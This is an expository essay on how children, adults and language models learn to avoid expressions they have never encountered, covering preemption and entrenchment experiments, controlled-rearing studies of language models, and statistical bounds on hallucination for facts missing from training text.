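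An invented language allows tighter control. In *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge taught 80 adults to speak one, the language of Freddie the frog. Each sentence consisted of a verb, such as "chila" (bounce), and one of two particles, "gos" or "kem". Everyone heard "chila gos" 64 times, "tombat kem" 64 times, and "coomo" 32 times with each particle.

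The two groups heard the same words and differed only in what the particles meant. In the preemption group, both particles described someone acting on an object, roughly "he dropped the ball" and "he made the ball drop". In the entrenchment group, "gos" meant that someone acted on the object, while "kem" meant only that the object moved, as in "the ball dropped". For this group, hearing "chila gos" added to their experience of "chila" but didn't give them a rival way to say what "chila kem" would mean.

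Participants then rated two phrases they had never heard, "chila kem" and "panjol kem", the second of which used a new verb, "panjol". If they had learned from the absence of "chila kem", they should have rated it lower than "panjol kem". The preemption group did, with a Bayes factor of 139, meaning the data fitted a difference 139 times better than no difference. In the entrenchment group the Bayes factor was 0.09, so the data fitted no difference about 11 times better.

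Samara and colleagues (2023), in *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment*, report five such studies with adults and children. All five found preemption and none found entrenchment, and three found positive evidence that entrenchment had no effect. The plan for the child version, in *General notes on update*, replaced the verbs with animal nouns such as "squeako" for a mouse. In the entrenchment condition, one particle marked a single animal and the other a group.

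These results suggest that, in the Bayesian calculation of how much an absence shows, a learner should count only the occasions when the missing form could have appeared. "Coomo" had shown everyone that a verb can split evenly between the particles. If either particle could have appeared in each of the 64 uses of "chila", the absence of "kem" would have been overwhelming evidence that "chila" doesn't allow it. The entrenchment group evidently didn't see it that way, which was reasonable, because someone who has heard only about groups of mice has no reason to think that the language forbids talking about one mouse.

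This design may also make entrenchment unusually hard to detect. The adults knew English, in which the equivalents of all four verbs allow both meanings ("he bounced the ball", "the ball bounced"), and they heard only 192 training sentences. Such an experiment could miss a weak effect that builds up over years, and the errors with "un-" suggest that entrenchment has some effect in real language.

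### A model that learns from its errors

Ambridge and colleagues ended their 2020 paper with a computer model in which both effects arise from one learning rule. The rule is a variant of an equation psychologists developed to explain how rats and mice learn associations.

Each training example stands for a sentence from the corpus. The input has 60 units that identify the verb, one unit that is on if the sentence expresses causation, and four that hold people's ratings of the verb's meaning. The output has three units, which for English stand for the "laughed the baby" pattern, the "made the baby laugh" pattern, and everything else. The three compete for probability through a softmax, as tokens do in a language model. After each sentence, the basic rule changes the weight w between an input and an output by

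Δw = η × (target − output) × input,

where the target is 1 for the pattern that occurred and 0 for the other two, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

To illustrate preemption with invented figures, suppose the model has been trained on many verbs like "break". For "laugh" with causation switched on, it gives 0.70 to "laughed the baby", 0.20 to "made the baby laugh" and 0.10 to the rest. When it then receives "Mom made the baby laugh", the errors are −0.70, +0.80 and −0.10, so the weights behind "laughed the baby" fall sharply.

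Now suppose the model receives "The baby laughed", with causation switched off. Early in training it may still give "laughed the baby" a substantial probability, and training on the sentence will lower it, which is entrenchment. But the model soon learns that sentences without causation take neither causal pattern. It may then give the right output a probability of 0.98 and "laughed the baby" only 0.015, which leaves little error to learn from. Anything it does learn counts against both causal patterns, so it hardly favours one over the other. In the simulations, the model had typically learned when to expect a causal pattern by about the fifth of 50 rounds of 10,000 sentences each. From then on, nearly all the competition was between the two causal patterns.

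The researchers compared the model's preferences between causal forms with people's, without training it on people's ratings of those forms. For the 60 verbs it had trained on, the correlation was about 0.75 in every language except K'iche'. When they trained it on 30 verbs and tested it on the other 30, the correlation was about 0.50. The model could use only the meaning ratings to predict the form for an unseen verb, so this second result supports the verb-meaning account. The English, Hebrew and Japanese versions also briefly favoured errors like "Someone laughed the boy" and then stopped, much as children do.

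A good fit doesn't show that children learn this way. The researchers gave the model the two competing patterns and told it whether each sentence expressed causation, both of which a child has to work out. For ratings of the "made" type alone, the correlations dropped to between 0.3 and 0.5. The researchers suggest that a fuller English version could learn to predict a sentence word by word, as a language model does.

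### Do children hear enough of the rival form?

Preemption can't help a child who hardly ever hears the rival form. This objection is strongest for adjectives such as "asleep", "afraid" and "alone". English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", although "the sleeping cat" is fine.

In *A-adjectives, statistical preemption, and the evidence*, Goldberg and Boyd (2015) describe their 2011 experiments on whether preemption could teach this restriction. They introduced students to invented adjectives, including some that resembled "asleep", such as "ablim" and "adax". Students who heard phrases like "the hamster that's ablim" later tended to avoid "the ablim hamster". They also avoided putting new adjectives of the same kind before a noun. But the effect disappeared if they had heard "the hamster that's ablim and proud of himself". English doesn't allow "the proud-of-himself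 hamster", so the speaker had another reason for the wording, and students didn't treat it as evidence that "ablim" can't come before a noun.

Yang (2015), in *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence*, asked what would happen if a child applied preemption to real speech. He searched just over 180,000 utterances addressed to children for relative clauses like "anything that is sharp" and found 65, containing 46 different adjectives, 28 of which also appeared before a noun. On Yang's reading of preemption, a child should conclude that the other 18 cannot appear there. That would be wrong for 12 of them, including "careful" and "annoying", and most of these mistakes remained when Yang looked for the adjectives before nouns in a larger corpus of 4.3 million words. The child would also miss 9 of the 12 adjectives like "asleep" in the first corpus, because those 9 never appeared in such a relative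 clause.

Yang's alternative does not rely on a form's absence as evidence. Like "asleep", words such as "here" and phrases such as "behind the fence" sound odd before a noun. Speakers strengthen these words and phrases in a distinctive way, as in "right here" or "right behind the fence". They use similar strengtheners in "wide awake", "fast asleep" and "right ahead", but they don't say "right nice". A child who notices the resemblance could treat "asleep" like "here" and avoid putting it before a noun.

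Only 8 of the 12 adjectives appeared with such a modifier in the larger corpus, so the child has to decide whether 8 are enough to generalise to all 12. Yang applies his Tolerance Principle, by which a rule covering N words is productive as long as the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

e ≤ N / ln N.

He derives it from the idea that exceptions slow down the use of a rule, so a rule with too many of them is no longer worth using. For N = 12, the limit is 4.8, so the rule would still be productive even if all four remaining adjectives were exceptions. The same formula explains why English can have about 120 irregular past tenses and still a productive "-ed", since a speaker needs to know only about 800 verbs in total for the rule to tolerate that many exceptions. The permitted share of exceptions shrinks as the class grows, from 40% of 12 words to 15% of 800.

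Goldberg and Boyd reply that Yang counted the wrong sentences. A relative clause is evidence against "the careful child" only if the speaker might otherwise have used that phrase, and other kinds of sentences can also provide such evidence. Children often hear "Be careful!", but this isn't evidence against "the careful child", because the alternative, "Be a careful child!", is too clumsy for anyone to expect. Goldberg and Boyd also consider Yang's corpus too small. Children in prosperous homes hear about 45 million words by the age of four, and even those who hear the fewest hear about 13 million.

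They add that the restriction seems to take years to learn. Yang had found no phrases like "the asleep cat" in 1.9 million words from children whose average age was under three, and concluded that they already knew the rule. But the children may have been repeating only the uses they had heard. When Hao gave children a version of the 2011 task, those under ten put words like "asleep" before a noun about as readily as other adjectives.

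Goldberg and Boyd also dispute Yang's positive evidence. They don't regard "across", "ahead", "apart", "around" and "away" as adjectives, and these make up five of his eight cases. Without them, only three of seven adjectives have the telltale modifier. The other four exceed the 3.6 exceptions the formula allows, so Yang's rule would fail. In a corpus of 450 million words, they found that "right", "well", "far" and "straight" almost never modify such adjectives, apart from "well aware". That search would have missed "wide awake" and "fast asleep", which are among Yang's examples. But they are still right that words for places appear before nouns, as in "the outside world", so a child who grouped "asleep" with them wouldn't learn from that to avoid "the asleep cat".

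Yang's counts are a strong objection if learners treat every relative clause as a sign that the speaker rejected the alternative, but a weaker one if learners notice why the speaker chose the clause. Goldberg and Boyd acknowledge that this dependence on context makes preempting evidence hard to count automatically. That also makes it hard to show that children hear enough of it. However, researchers can choose every sentence a language model learns from, so they can remove the rival forms and test whether the model still avoids the error.

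## Do language models learn that an expression is unattested?

An expression is unattested for a learner if it has never occurred in the text or speech the learner has received. A language model for which "Mom laughed the baby" is unattested gets no signal about that sentence as a whole, but it does get a signal whenever other text appears where part of the sentence could have.

### What the training loss does with an absence

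Each training step pushes the logits at a position in proportion to the difference between what occurred and what the model predicted. The log probability of a token is its logit minus the log of the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the vocabulary. Differentiating this gives the change in the logit of any token i:

Δzᵢ = η × (yᵢ − pᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all the others, pᵢ is the probability the model had given to token i, and η is the step size. Suppose the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first one occurs. The logits change by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 times the step size. The computer model that learned to avoid "laughed the baby" used the same error term.

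Training therefore pushes down an absent token most when the model had given it a high probability. A token with a probability of 0.3 gets 3,000 times the downward push of one with a probability of 0.0001 when neither occurs. This resembles the Bayesian calculation, in which a missing form is informative only if the learner should have heard it by now.

A real model computes its logits from parameters that many words and contexts share, so training on a sentence with one verb also changes the predictions for others. As a toy example, suppose the logit for an object after a verb is the sum of two weights, one belonging to that verb and one shared by all verbs, and the step size is 1. The model is first trained on "The baby laughed", where it gave an object a probability of 0.3. Both weights fall by 0.3, so the logit for an object after "laughed" falls by 0.6. The model is then trained on two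 sentences like "Mom rolled the ball", where it gave an object a probability of 0.6 each time. Each sentence raises the shared weight by about 0.4. The logit for an object after "laughed" is now about 0.2 higher than at the start, although "laughed" has appeared only without an object. After many more uses of "laugh", the verb's own weight can fall far enough to offset this, but a rare verb may not occur often enough.

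The loss also works one token at a time, which matters for the dispute between entrenchment and preemption. In "The baby laughed.", the full stop occurs where an object could have, so the probability of an object after "laughed" falls. The end of "Mom made the baby laugh." has much the same effect. That sentence is the rival of "Mom laughed the baby", but the loss doesn't compare the two sentences as wholes. Its only further effect is to lower the probability of "laughed" after "Mom", where "made" occurs instead. If the model had given "laughed" a probability of 0.002 there, this effect is tiny, and it counts just as much against "Mom laughed", which is good English.

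The loss itself therefore gives a rival form no special role. A model could still give it one if it learned to represent what the speaker wanted to say. Ambridge and colleagues' computer model received the intended meaning as an input, whereas a language model has to infer it from the surrounding text.

### Verbs that resist the passive

To find out how missing evidence affects what a model learns, researchers use controlled rearing, in which they train models from scratch on versions of a corpus with chosen evidence removed and compare the results. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2024) applies this method to English verbs that resist the passive. Speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting". They can't be rejecting it merely because they have never heard it, since they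 accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", which most of them have probably never heard either.

The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 117 million parameters. They learned from 100 million words of web text, roughly as much language as an English speaker encounters by adolescence. For 28 verbs, Leong and Linzen measured the "passive drop", which is how much lower a passive sentence scores than its active counterpart. The scores were log probabilities for the models and ratings from 0 to 100 for people. Across verbs, the models' passive drops correlated with people's at 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a simpler model that tracks only sequences of up to three words. On an older and less consistent set of human ratings, covering 475 verbs, the correlation for the GPT-2-style models was only 0.42.

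The researchers then altered the training corpus. In the original, "drop" occurred 3,279 times in active sentences with an object and 1,146 times in the passive. For "last", the counts were 723 and 4. They deleted sentences until "drop" had 3,253 active and 18 passive uses, the same ratio as "last". They did this for every combination of four ordinary verbs and three resistant ones, and trained five models on each of the 12 altered corpora. In all 12 cases, the ordinary verb's passive drop grew by between 2 and 4 points of log probability, while other verbs showed no significant change. It reached the level of the resistant verb's passive drop in only one case, where the resistant verb's own drop had unexpectedly shrunk.

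This shows that the balance of active and passive uses affects the model's preference, but isn't the only influence. It is weaker evidence that the model learns from absence, because deleting more than a thousand passives of "drop" removes examples the model could have imitated. Even a learner that inferred nothing from the missing examples would probably favor the passive less.

Leong and Linzen avoided this problem in a further experiment by adding an invented verb to the corpus in up to 2,000 active sentences and never in the passive. The verb's passive drop grew as the verb occurred more often, as entrenchment predicts. However, test sentences containing the verb also became more probable overall, because the model had trained on more examples of it. The drop may therefore have grown because active sentences gained more probability than passive ones, rather than because the passive became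 less probable.

They also tested Pinker's idea that the passive suits verbs whose object undergoes a change. When they put "cost" and "resemble" into active sentences written for verbs like "drop", their passive drops shrank, but "last" showed no consistent change. The invented verb showed a small and barely significant effect in the opposite direction, with a larger passive drop when it had replaced words like "murdered" than when it had replaced words like "bordered". The paper's closing discussion describes the effect of meaning as if it were always in the expected direction, but the results were mixed.

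### Does a rival form count against an unseen one?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models learn by preemption and reached different conclusions. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) concluded that they do. They tested 14 models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, using surprisal, which is −log₂ p for a word with probability p. A word with one more bit of surprisal is half as probable. For each of 120 verb-pattern combinations, they subtracted the average surprisal per word of the conventional form ("donated the paintings to the museum") from that of the unconventional form ("donated the museum the paintings").

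In a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters, this gap averaged 2.41 bits per word for verbs like "donate", which overwhelmingly occur in one of the two patterns, and 0.33 for verbs like "give", which occur in both. Across 80 such verbs, the gap had a correlation of 0.79 with people's preferences. To separate preemption from entrenchment, Guo and colleagues compared 20 verbs with one dominant rival form to 20 with none, matched for overall frequency. The gap was 2.36 bits for verbs with a dominant rival and 0.91 bits for those without, whereas the two groups should have had similar gaps if only overall frequency mattered.

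Guo and colleagues took this design from Robenalt and Goldberg's study of human judgements, but they cite the wrong paper for it, one about how attention affects people's estimates of frequency and duration. They describe 108 people rating 24 causative verbs on a seven-point scale, but in the original study the 108 people rated sentences with 28 verbs of several kinds on a five-point scale.

In their human study, Robenalt and Goldberg compared verbs by their overall frequency. They didn't try to count rival forms, because someone would have had to check tens of thousands of examples by hand. Guo and colleagues nevertheless write that the frequency of the rival form predicted how unacceptable people found a sentence. The study supports the idea that it matters whether a rival exists, but it doesn't show that people keep track of how often they encounter it.

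The corpus counts behind the computer study raise a similar doubt. For verbs like "laugh", Guo and colleagues compared uses with and without an object, but left sentences like "made her laugh" out of their main counts. Those are the sentences that should matter if the preemption hypothesis is right. Guo and colleagues report that including them made little difference to the scores.

To test whether frequency had a causal effect, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 5,000 sentences at a time, varying how often ten verbs appeared in each pattern. Ten other verbs received balanced examples for comparison.

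| Change to the fine-tuning sentences | Change in the gap (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Three times as many conventional forms | +0.73 |
| Equal numbers of both forms | −0.43 |
| Three times as many unconventional forms | −0.29 |
| Balanced examples of other verbs | +0.03 |

Adding conventional forms widened the gap more than adding unconventional forms narrowed it, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that an established form inhibits its rival. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that conventional forms already dominated the model's pretraining text, so fine-tuning on them reinforced a strong pattern and fine-tuning on unconventional forms had to work against it. Only the first row of the table tests learning from a rival form. In the next two rows the model received examples of the unconventional form itself, so the smaller gap is unsurprising.

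### What happens without the rival form?

Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, object that the gap depends partly on the surprisal of the form whose frequency the fine-tuning changed. In an invented example, "donated the museum the paintings" starts at a surprisal of 6 bits per word and "donated the paintings to the museum" at 4, a gap of 2. Fine-tuning on the conventional form lowers its surprisal to 3. Because the two sentences share most of their words, it also lowers the surprisal of the unconventional form, to 5.5. The gap has grown to 2.5, which looks like preemption, but the model now assigns the unconventional form about 40% more probability per word than before.

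They also object that GPT-2 already preferred the conventional forms before fine-tuning, so changing that preference afterwards can't show how the model acquired it. Guo and colleagues accept this limitation and call controlled rearing the stronger test.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. They chose six verbs that normally take no object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". They first confirmed that a model trained on the whole corpus preferred sentences like "Tommy made Mary laugh" to ones like "Tommy laughed Mary". The preference was correctly reversed for verbs such as "hit" and "push", so it didn't simply reflect a bias toward the word "made".

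"Laugh" occurred as a verb 1,781 times, 99 of them in the rival pattern, which includes "made her laugh" and similar uses of "let" and "get". The researchers prepared one corpus without those 99 sentences and another that kept them but lost 99 other uses of "laugh". The verb was equally common in both, so any difference had to come from the kind of sentence removed. They did the same for the other five verbs, and trained five models on each version. To avoid the problem with the gap, they measured only how improbable each model found the unseen form, "Tommy laughed Mary". (They reduced all verbs to their basic form, so that the model would pool its evidence from "laugh", "laughs" and "laughed".)

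If preemption works as the theory says, a model trained without the rival form "made her laugh" should assign a higher probability to "Tommy laughed Mary", because nothing has blocked it. For most of the verbs, the probability was lower instead, so training on the rival form had apparently made the unattested form more probable, if anything. One sentence in the paper's results section reverses this result, but the summary, discussion and appendix all give the direction reported here.

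When the researchers measured the gap instead, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" seemed to show preemption after all. The models that had kept the rival form assigned it a higher probability, which widened the gap, but they also assigned a higher probability to the unseen form. Wang and colleagues had warned about this illusion, and it appeared in their own models.

The result changed when the researchers removed the 7,452 sentences containing the rival pattern for every verb in the corpus, and compared this with removing the same number of other sentences. The unseen forms tended to become more probable without the rival pattern, as preemption predicts, though the effect was generally weak.

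Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned how similar the two patterns are, not that they compete. English speakers say both "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil". A model that learns from such verbs that the patterns go together may treat "made the baby laugh" as a reason to expect "laughed the baby". Removing the rival pattern everywhere would destroy this link, which could explain why the direction changed.

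One of their additional tests fits this explanation poorly. They removed the rival pattern only for 174 verbs that take no object, such as "laugh", and left it in place for verbs like "boil", so the models could still learn the link. The effect still mostly went in the direction of preemption, though not for "laugh". It seems that rival sentences for many verbs can together count as evidence against an unseen pattern, even if those for a single verb do not.

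They also compared the model's loss on both kinds of test sentence before and after each batch of training text that contained the rival form, such as "made her laugh". If preemption were occurring, the loss should fall for "made Mary laugh" and rise for "laughed Mary". Instead, the two losses generally moved together. This is consistent with the model treating one form as evidence for the other, but there is a simpler possible explanation. The test sentences share their nouns and their verb, and a batch contains about 8,000 tokens of other text, so anything that improves the model's general grasp of such sentences would lower both losses. The researchers did not compare these batches with batches that contained only other uses of the verb.

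The single-verb experiments can't show whether entrenchment works, because both versions of the corpus lost the same number of uses of each verb. The rival pattern occurred only 15 times for "smile", and repeating the experiments with ordinary word forms reversed the direction of the effect for "smile" and "sneeze". Wang and colleagues say that larger models or more text might produce stronger preemption.

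Even so, those studies provide the better test of preemption, because they manipulated the evidence from the start and measured the unseen form by itself. Guo and colleagues show that much larger models, like people, prefer the conventional form most strongly where one form dominates. That preference could arise even if the conventional form never made the unseen one less probable.

A text-only model might miss preemption partly because it doesn't see what the speaker is describing. In the experiments on Freddie the frog's language, people learned from absence when the missing form could have expressed the same meaning. A child who watches her father tickle the baby and hears "I made her laugh" knows what he meant and can notice what he didn't say. A model gets only the sentence and the surrounding text. Wang and colleagues suggest giving models descriptions of the scene to see whether preemption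 then appears.

### What does the indirect evidence consist of?

To find out which sentences most influence how a model treats an unseen form, researchers can add chosen sentences to its training text and see whether it draws the right conclusion. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, inserted sentences with invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia. To teach a model that "wug" is feminine, for example, they used the test sentence itself ("wug has devoted herself"), the same construction with different words ("wug is painting herself"), or a different construction ("wug judges her work"). Each invented word appeared up to 100 times. The models learned from exact copies of the test sentences, though faster for some rules than for others. For some rules they failed to learn even from sentences that differed from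 the test sentences only in their words, and they rarely learned from different constructions.

These results suggest that small models make poor use of indirect evidence, but the researchers decided in advance which sentences ought to help. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, instead started with the model's preference and searched the whole corpus for the sentences that led to it.

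They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a training sentence had counted for less, without training it again. For each of 15 grammatical rules, they took pairs of good and bad sentences and computed a loss that is high when the model fails to prefer the good one. If a training sentence were left out, the change in this loss would be approximately

(1/N) × qᵀH⁻¹g,

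where N is the number of training sentences, g is the gradient of the model's loss on that sentence, and q is the gradient of the loss on the test pairs. A gradient lists how much a quantity would change if each parameter changed slightly. If g and q point in similar directions, learning from the sentence also improves the model's preference on the test pairs. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the finished model, and because it is far too large to invert exactly, Dai and colleagues used an approximation. They also adjusted the scores so that sentences with unusually large gradients wouldn't dominate the list.

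They then excluded direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the construction under test, and took the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. To check that these sentences mattered, they trained new models without them. Accuracy on new test pairs fell more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 rules and all five starting points for training. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

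The models relied mostly on indirect evidence. For 14 of the 15 rules, direct evidence made up less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences overall. The indirect evidence shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than random sentences did, and few in total, but it often shared part of their structure. One test checks whether a model prefers "themselves" to "itself" in a sentence about "a lot of patients who can sell some couch". The influential sentences for this rule include "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It lacks the clause inside the subject that makes the test hard, but it connects a plural subject with "themselves". For the 11 rules where Dai and colleagues could compare structure, the influential sentences met the structural conditions for direct evidence at a median of 4.7 times the rate for random sentences.

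The influential sentences were also fairly specific to each rule. Removing the sentences for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points and on each of the other rules by 0.3. Accuracy tended to fall most on rules the models had barely learned. But the models had scored 82% on a rule about the word "only", and their accuracy on it fell by 42 points more than after a random removal, so a model can apparently perform well on a rule while depending on a small part of its training text.

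The study does not show how much of this evidence is negative. It measures the margin between a good sentence and a bad one, which grows if the good sentence becomes more probable or the bad one less probable. Training on a sentence about personalities portraying themselves might make "themselves" more probable, "itself" less probable, or both. The models were also small, with 67 million parameters, and the researchers didn't check by hand whether their filters had missed some direct evidence. Still, the retraining shows that what a model learns about one construction depends heavily on sentences that contain only parts of it.

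### Improbable, unacceptable or never seen

The claim that a model knows nobody uses an expression can mean that the model gives the expression a low probability, distinguishes it from acceptable ones, or can report never having encountered it. The experiments on verbs mostly concern probability, which is a poor guide to acceptability unless researchers choose the comparison carefully.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why. They treat a sentence as the result of a message someone wants to express, which they then put into words either correctly or with an error. The probability of a sentence s is

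P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

where m is the message, g says whether the speaker followed the grammar, and the sum runs over all combinations of the two. An ungrammatical sentence with a common message can therefore be more probable than a grammatical one with an unusual message. GPT-2, for instance, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom have reason to mention more than one moon.

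If two sentences express the same message and differ by a single error, the probability of the message, P(m), is roughly the same for both, so the difference in the sentences' probabilities mainly reflects the error. Hu and colleagues tested this account on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. Within pairs, differences in probability correlated with differences in people's judgements. When they ignored the pairing, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. This agrees with Clark and Lappin's argument that no single probability cut-off can separate the two.

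A model may still represent acceptability separately from probability. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) looked for this in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. A model represents the text it processes as a long list of numbers. Li and Kim averaged these lists over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction along which the two groups differ. They then classified new sentences by their position along this direction.

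The method separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a wide range of models, and differences in probability could not fully explain the separation. A direction found with one kind of error also worked for many others, and to some extent for other languages. So the models contain information about grammaticality beyond a sentence's probability. The experiment doesn't show that they use this information when they write, because the researchers labelled the sentences and drew the dividing line.

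Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is a different test. Hu and colleagues point out that a model that had never encountered the word "grammatical" could have learned the same grammar and still be unable to answer.

Whether an expression occurred in the training text is a separate question from whether it is acceptable. "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" may be new to a model and still be good English, while "He am tired" may have occurred several times and still be wrong. A good measure of grammaticality should accept the first and reject the second, so it can't also show which expressions the model has seen. Probability can't show this either, because an expression that occurred once in a trillion words may have nearly the same probability as one that never occurred, especially if similar expressions have raised the probability of the unseen one.

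A search found no study of whether language models can report that an expression never occurred in their training text. This is the closest of the three abilities to what abstention requires, because a model that declines to name a stranger's birthday has to respond to a gap in what it has learned. Pretraining does little to encourage this ability, because "I've never heard anyone say that", like "I don't know", describes the writer's experience and not the model's. Researchers could test for it directly with controlled rearing, by asking a model about expressions they had removed from its corpus and about equally improbable ones they had left in.

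## Does the same inference work for facts the training text barely covers?

When a learner rejects "He am tired", it relies on words that appear in many other sentences. A grammatical rule covers many sentences, so the learner can use some of them to estimate how often the missing form would have appeared if speakers allowed it. An arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, can't be inferred from other facts of the same kind, so a model can be trained on a million birthdays and still have no information about Ilse Marrow's.

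### Patterns and arbitrary facts

Suppose the training text never gives the birthday of Ilse Marrow, the fictional piano tuner. Leaving aside 29 February, there are 365 statements of the form "Ilse Marrow's birthday is 9 March". None of them appears in the text, but one is true. A learner that treated absent statements as false would reject the true one along with the other 364.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The probability of a date d, given that the text doesn't mention her birthday, is

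P(d | silence) = P(silence | d) × P(d) / Σₑ P(silence | e) × P(e),

where the sum runs over all 365 dates e. The text was just as likely to leave out her birthday if it was 9 March as if it was 10 March, so P(silence | d) cancels, and each date keeps its starting probability of 1/365. The calculation for "donate" worked because the two possibilities predicted different amounts of silence.

A claim's absence from the training text can still be evidence that it is false. If Marrow had won a Nobel Prize, a large corpus would probably mention it many times, so a model that has never seen such a statement has good reason to think she didn't. A model that has often read that Einstein was born on 14 March can also rule out other dates, because a person has only one birthday. But a model can't infer much from a claim's absence if the text would rarely mention it even if it were true.

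A more capable model can learn more patterns, but it can't work out arbitrary facts missing from its training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A model that uses only the previous two words, "out of", can't tell whether "her" or "his" comes next, and must be wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common. A model that uses more of the preceding words can learn the pattern, but it still can't learn a birthday that its training text doesn't contain.

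### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that fits its training text well must make errors of this kind. Their proof compares generating statements with sorting them into valid and invalid ones. A model that generates only valid statements has in effect solved the sorting problem, so if sorting is hard, generating without error must be hard too. *Nature* published a later version of their work in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

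The proof divides all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, which favours the model, since real text contains many. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in E.

Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid strings, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model's own probabilities supply the classifier: a string passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let m be the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong. Then

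err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The test exists only for the proof, and nobody has to run it. The factor of 2 appears because valid strings and errors each make up half the test, so doubling m gives the share of errors that pass plus the share of the training distribution that fails.

The model assigns a probability above 1/|E| to every error that passes. So if a tenth of all errors pass, the model generates those errors more than a tenth of the time.

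If part of the training distribution falls on strings below the threshold, the model must put about the same share of its own probability there. Valid strings can account for only a little of this share, at most 1/|E| each and |V|/|E| in total, so the rest must be on errors.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that those strings make up. A small δ means the model is calibrated in a weak sense, like a weather forecaster who predicts rain on 30% of days in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

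Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the two totals differed, the model could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every string above the threshold by the same constant, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. A model that can approximate such a simple adjustment should have made it by the end of training.

When asked for Marrow's birthday, the model that copies the writers names a random date 96% of the time and abstains 4% of the time. There are 364 errors and two valid replies, so |V|/|E| is about 0.0055. Each date has a probability of 0.0026, just below the threshold of 0.0027, so the classifier rejects all of them. It correctly rejects the 364 false dates and accepts "I don't know", but it also rejects the true date, which makes up 96% of the valid half of the test, so m is 0.48. With δ at zero, the bound implies that the model names a wrong date at least 95.5% of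 the time. The actual rate is 95.7%.

### What the singleton rate measures

Across many questions, the error rate depends on how many answers the training text leaves out. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them, which I. J. Good published in 1953. By this estimate, the probability that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items so far that occurred exactly once.

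To see why, suppose someone collects a thousand birthday statements at random and then one more. The last statement is new exactly when it occurs only once among all 1,001. Each of the 1,001 was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the expected share of the 1,001 that occur only once.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to a simplified world of arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all the others. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, any learning method produces a model with

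err ≥ sr − 2/L − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where L is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance in the sample and shrinks as the sample grows.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of a corpus in which 20% of birthday facts appear once, and concludes that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact bound is lower. Suppose the corpus contains 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them the only mention of that person's birthday. The bound is then 20% minus 0.5 points for the second term and 1.5 for the third, or about 18%, minus δ. With only a million statements and the same 20% share, the third term is almost 12 points and the bound falls to about 7.7%, minus δ. The theorem also shows that the bound is close to the best possible. For the larger corpus, some perfectly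 calibrated model errs no more than about 20.1% of the time.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 80 million statements concern a million well-known people, then about 95% of the people in the corpus appear only once. The error rate likewise assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training text, so users who ask mostly about obscure people would see more errors.

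A calibrated model can come close to the theorem's bound by getting right every birthday it has seen, even once, and making all its errors on birthdays it has never seen. So the theorem doesn't imply that the model must get the singletons themselves wrong. The singletons matter because their number indicates how many birthdays the model hasn't seen. A real model may well fail to learn a fact from one mention, but those errors would be additional.

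### What if the text contains plenty of abstentions?

Kalai and colleagues write that their account explains hallucination "even when training data contain IDK" ("I don't know"). This is correct, but the amount of abstention in the training data may still matter.

The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* assumes that writers answer a given question correctly with probability α and otherwise abstain. Turing's estimate normally covers everything unseen, but the proof narrows it to cases where the training text never answers a question and a writer would answer it if it came up again. Abstentions don't count, so the bound falls as writers abstain more often on questions the training text never answers.

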